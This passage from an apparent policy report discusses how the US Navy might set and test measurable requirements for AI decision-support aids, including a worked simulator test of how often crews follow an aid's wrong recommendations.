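The main source for the radar entry is Lockheed Martin's *How Faster Delivery, Higher Quality and Teamwork*, a vendor's account of its own product, though Watermolen also reports machine learning in Aegis radars. In February 2023, Pyle expected the Integrated Combat System to become a formal programme within two or three years, but it had no firm timeline, according to Inside Defense. The Navy chose Lockheed Martin to design and integrate the system that October (ASDNews' *US Navy Selects LM to Develop Integrated Combat System* (2023)). In an undated Seapower interview, the Navy's digital director said she was still trying to get the requirements for decision support tools right.

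Those requirements matter because the public statements contain no figure that an aid must meet. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the July strategy includes directions with deadlines, and MeriTalk reports that it includes a framework for measuring how quickly the Navy adapts to change. Both can show whether the organisation is making progress. The Navy's announcement mentions no error rate, no limit on false alarms and no standard for a crew working with an aid. Trump's memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so someone else must specify the requirements and conditions. It also gave officials until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Babick asks for AI that reduces the crew's burden "measurably" but doesn't propose a measure. Stricter requirements may exist in contracts or classified documents.

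The Navy readily uses specific figures in other areas. Caudle confirmed in CSIS's *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions with the Chief of Naval Operations* (2026) that he aims to have 80% of the force ready to surge into combat. He also said that his staff had turned the Fighting Instructions into a list of tasks, each with one accountable officer. Vernazza, speaking to the same audience that heard his plans for AI, said his command had cut 13 weeks from some training.

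A comparable requirement for an aid could state that crews must follow no more than 5% of its wrong recommendations. If crews in a simulator were shown 59 planted errors and followed none, the Navy could be 95% confident that they met the standard. If they followed one, it would need 93 planted errors in total to be as confident. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong, the shorter test would take 1,180 recommendations. Several crews could share these, although errors by the same crew are not fully independent. The Navy would also need to limit how many correct recommendations crews reject, because a crew that ignored the aid would pass the first test.

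CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal decisions and regular certification for units that use these aids. Both would be good times to give such a test and to repeat it with the aid switched off. Vernazza's command and the Naval Postgraduate School planned to start an applied AI master's programme in June 2026. Its students could design the tests, but crews about to deploy should be the ones taking them.
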